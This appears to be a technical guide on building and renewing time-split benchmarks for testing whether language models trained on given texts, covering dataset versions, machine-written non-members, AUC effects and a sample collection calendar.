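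*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) keeps the long gap but holds the subject fixed. Its dataset, WikiMIA-2024 Hard, pairs the 2016 version of a Wikipedia summary with a version of the same summary from 2024 or later that differs in length by at most 20%. Using the same subject removes most of the difference in topic, but the newer version can still contain recent dates and names. It can also share most of its sentences with versions from 2018 or 2021 that the model trained on. The dataset is therefore better suited to testing which version of an article a model learned than whether it trained on the article at all.

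### Benchmarks that keep collecting new text

Each renewal of WikiMIA was a separate project that started to go out of date once its builders stopped collecting text. Other benchmarks are designed to be updated. LiveBench adds recently published questions, and LiveCodeBench adds recently published programming problems. AntiLeak-Bench automatically writes questions from facts that have changed since a model's cutoff. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that such datasets are often useful only briefly, because developers soon train on them.

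In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measure how well a model predicts newly published text, rather than asking it questions. Their July 2026 edition has 7,000 samples, 500 from each of 14 categories such as news, fiction, mathematics papers and Python code. They remove near-duplicates and standardise the characters, then cut each sample to at most 3,584 tokens under eight tokenisers, so that every model receives the same text.

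Their score is the compression rate, the size of the text after ideal compression with the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size:

$$\text{CR}(x) = 100 \cdot \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{8 \times \text{bytes in } x}$$

The invented ferry sentence has a total log-probability of −23.4, or 33.8 bits. It is 58 bytes (464 bits) long, so its compression rate is 33.8/464, or 7.3%, where a lower rate means better prediction. The measure contains the same information as the loss attack, but dividing by bytes lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

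The samples could also serve as non-members for any model released before July 2026. However, the compression scores do not measure contamination, because training on more recent names and events also improves the scores of models with later cutoffs.

Renewal is much harder when each item must be a difficult task. *BioStudyBench* started with 404,019 biomedical records from July to September 2026. Automatic filters kept 2,131 studies that made a testable claim from public data. Further screening, which included removing findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question alone, left 25 tasks, or about one for every 16,000 records. The benchmark is stated to expire once the models under test have cutoffs later than September 2026. The pipeline can then build another set from newer papers, though that set may also be small.

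How often to renew a benchmark depends on its use. A benchmark for comparing test scores can age considerably within a year. Thomas and colleagues used each LiveCodeBench month to predict a model's score in a later month, and the error more than doubled as the gap grew from one month to twelve. A membership benchmark needs new non-members only when, and as soon as, a researcher wants to test a newer model.

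### Private test sets

A builder can slow a benchmark's expiry by keeping the test questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, has a public leaderboard but releases only unscored sample questions. TRUCE either lets a trusted party run the tests or brings the model and the questions together in a secure computing environment.

Secrecy works well for newly written questions but less well for a time-split benchmark of Wikipedia pages, which developers can collect from Wikipedia itself. Withholding the benchmark only prevents extra copies of its extracts from spreading. A builder might still publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the files) at the start and keep the files private until the first results are in. Once the files are released, anyone could use the hash to check that the builder had not swapped texts after seeing the scores.

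Testing a commercial model also means sending the texts to its developer. The builder should therefore check the service's data terms and not assume that a private benchmark is still unseen after the first test.

### Comparing results between versions

Names such as WikiMIA-24 are too vague to identify a benchmark. WikiMIA-24 and WikiMIA-2024 Hard are different datasets, and the year in each name refers only to the non-members. A version label should give both date windows, the text length and the release number, for example "members 2015–2016, non-members March–September 2025, 32 words, release 1".

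Scores from different versions are not directly comparable either. Suppose Min-K% Prob scores 0.70 for an old model on WikiMIA and 0.75 for a new one on WikiMIA-25. The higher score need not mean that the new model memorised more, because Pythia's score rose by 0.078 between the same two benchmarks though the model was the same. Subtracting Pythia's rise from the new model's score would probably overcorrect, because WikiMIA-25's non-members are five years newer than Pythia's training data and may be only months newer than the new model's.

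It is safer to run both models on the newest version, as Tan and colleagues do with 80 models on the same July 2026 text. For membership tests, both models must also have trained on the members, so it helps to keep a sample of old members beside the newer ones. The builder can use the old sample to compare models of different ages and the newer one to test for memorisation with a smaller date gap.

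When an old model is no longer available, a benchmark's builder can still compare it with a new one if successive versions of the benchmark overlap. For example, if the benchmark comes in monthly batches and two successive versions share two months, the builder can compare the old model's saved scores on those months with the new model's. The shared months must be late enough that neither model was trained on text from them.

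### Machine-written text among the non-members

Recent text also differs from older text in that chatbots wrote some of it. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on two of their web collections. Its average estimate was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of four phrases typical of chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", also rose sharply. Such detectors make mistakes, and the proportions on Wikipedia and arXiv may differ from those on the general web. Still, non-members from 2025 or later may contain quite a lot of chatbot prose, while members from before 2017 contain practically none.

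Membership detectors tend to mistake machine-written text for training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found this with open models of several sizes and with GPT-3.5, even when a different and possibly larger model had written the text. This is probably because language models choose words to which other language models also assign high probability. A benchmark builder should therefore not replace scarce non-members with machine-written text.

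In a date split, the effect works against the usual temporal shift. Let g be the share of non-members that a machine wrote, A the detector's AUC against the human-written ones and M its AUC against the machine-written ones. Then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-g)A + gM$$

Suppose a detector would score 0.60 if members and non-members differed only in membership. The date gap raises A to 0.70, but a quarter of the non-members are machine-written, and M is only 0.30. The measured AUC is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. Next year's version of the benchmark, with more machine-written text, would give a lower AUC.

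A benchmark builder can run an AI-text detector on both groups and remove every text that scores above the same threshold. Nearly all the texts it removes from a pre-2017 sample must be human-written, so the share removed from that sample estimates the filter's false positive rate. If the filter removes 4% of the old texts and 19% of the new ones, roughly 15% of the new texts are probably machine-written, plus any the filter missed. Taking the members from after 2022 is a simpler way to reduce the mismatch.

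### A renewal calendar

The wait for enough new texts depends on the source. WikiMIA-25's non-members cover seven months, which works out at about 125 texts a month at 64 words and 76 at 128. At those rates, a builder would wait this long for a standard error of 0.02 or 0.01:

| Source | 420 texts per side (0.02) | 1,670 texts per side (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, 64 words | 3.4 months | 13 months |
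| Wikipedia events, 128 words | 5.6 months | 22 months |
| arXiv abstracts | About a day | About five days |

The Wikipedia estimates may be too pessimistic. WikiMIA-25 has more texts at 64 words than at 32, which suggests that each page went into only one length group. If so, cutting every page to 32 words would provide about 309 texts a month, and collecting 1,670 would take just over five months. Otherwise, the more precise benchmark would take longer to build than the year of model access that companies usually promise.

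arXiv is much faster, but academic papers gave the weakest membership signal in OLMo-Detect, so a quick arXiv benchmark may only confirm that detectors do poorly on papers.

Suppose a developer releases a commercial model on 16 November 2026, with a stated cutoff of 30 June 2026 and no date for its last training data. A builder using 64-word Wikipedia extracts could proceed as follows:

| Date | Step |
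|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Record the model's full identifier, documented dates and earliest retirement date |
| 14 December 2026 | Safe date, four weeks after release |
| 1 January 2027 | Start collecting pages about new events |
| 1 February 2027 | Try out the date questions and blind baseline on January's pages, about 125 |
| 30 April 2027 | Stop collecting, with about 500 pages |
| 1 May 2027 | Save the pages and assemble the members |
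| May 2027 | Clean both groups, then run the blind baseline and a control model |
| 1 June 2027 | Run the detector on the new model |
| 16 November 2027 | Earliest retirement, if the developer promises a year |

Starting at the stated cutoff would provide enough pages by the release date, but all of them would predate the safe date.

The members come from January to April 2026, saved as they stood on 1 May 2026, so editors have had the same time to revise both groups. This window ends two months before the stated cutoff, and the training data may include little text from so late a period, so the builder prepares a second set of members from the same months of 2025. If the detector scores higher with the 2025 members, either more of them were in the training data or the wider date gap makes them easier to separate from the non-members. Running the control model on both sets can help distinguish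 these explanations.

With a target of 500 pages, the filters can remove 80 before the standard error exceeds 0.02. February's trial, with a standard error of 0.037, is too small to support a conclusion, but it can reveal a formatting fault early enough to fix it.

For a builder who uses papers instead, a window that opens on 1 January is risky. *BioStudyBench* found that some databases fill in 1 January when the full date is missing, so a paper from later in the year can appear to date from the first day. *BioStudyBench* also checked for each paper's earliest appearance anywhere, which ruled out 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

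The developer may release a successor before the benchmark is finished. If the successor comes out on 8 February 2027, twelve weeks after the first model, its safe date is 8 March and its first full month is April. Of the four months collected so far, only April is usable for both models. The builder can test the first model in June as planned, keep collecting until the end of July, and then run both models on the pages from April to July. The first model should still be available then, with about three and a half months to spare.
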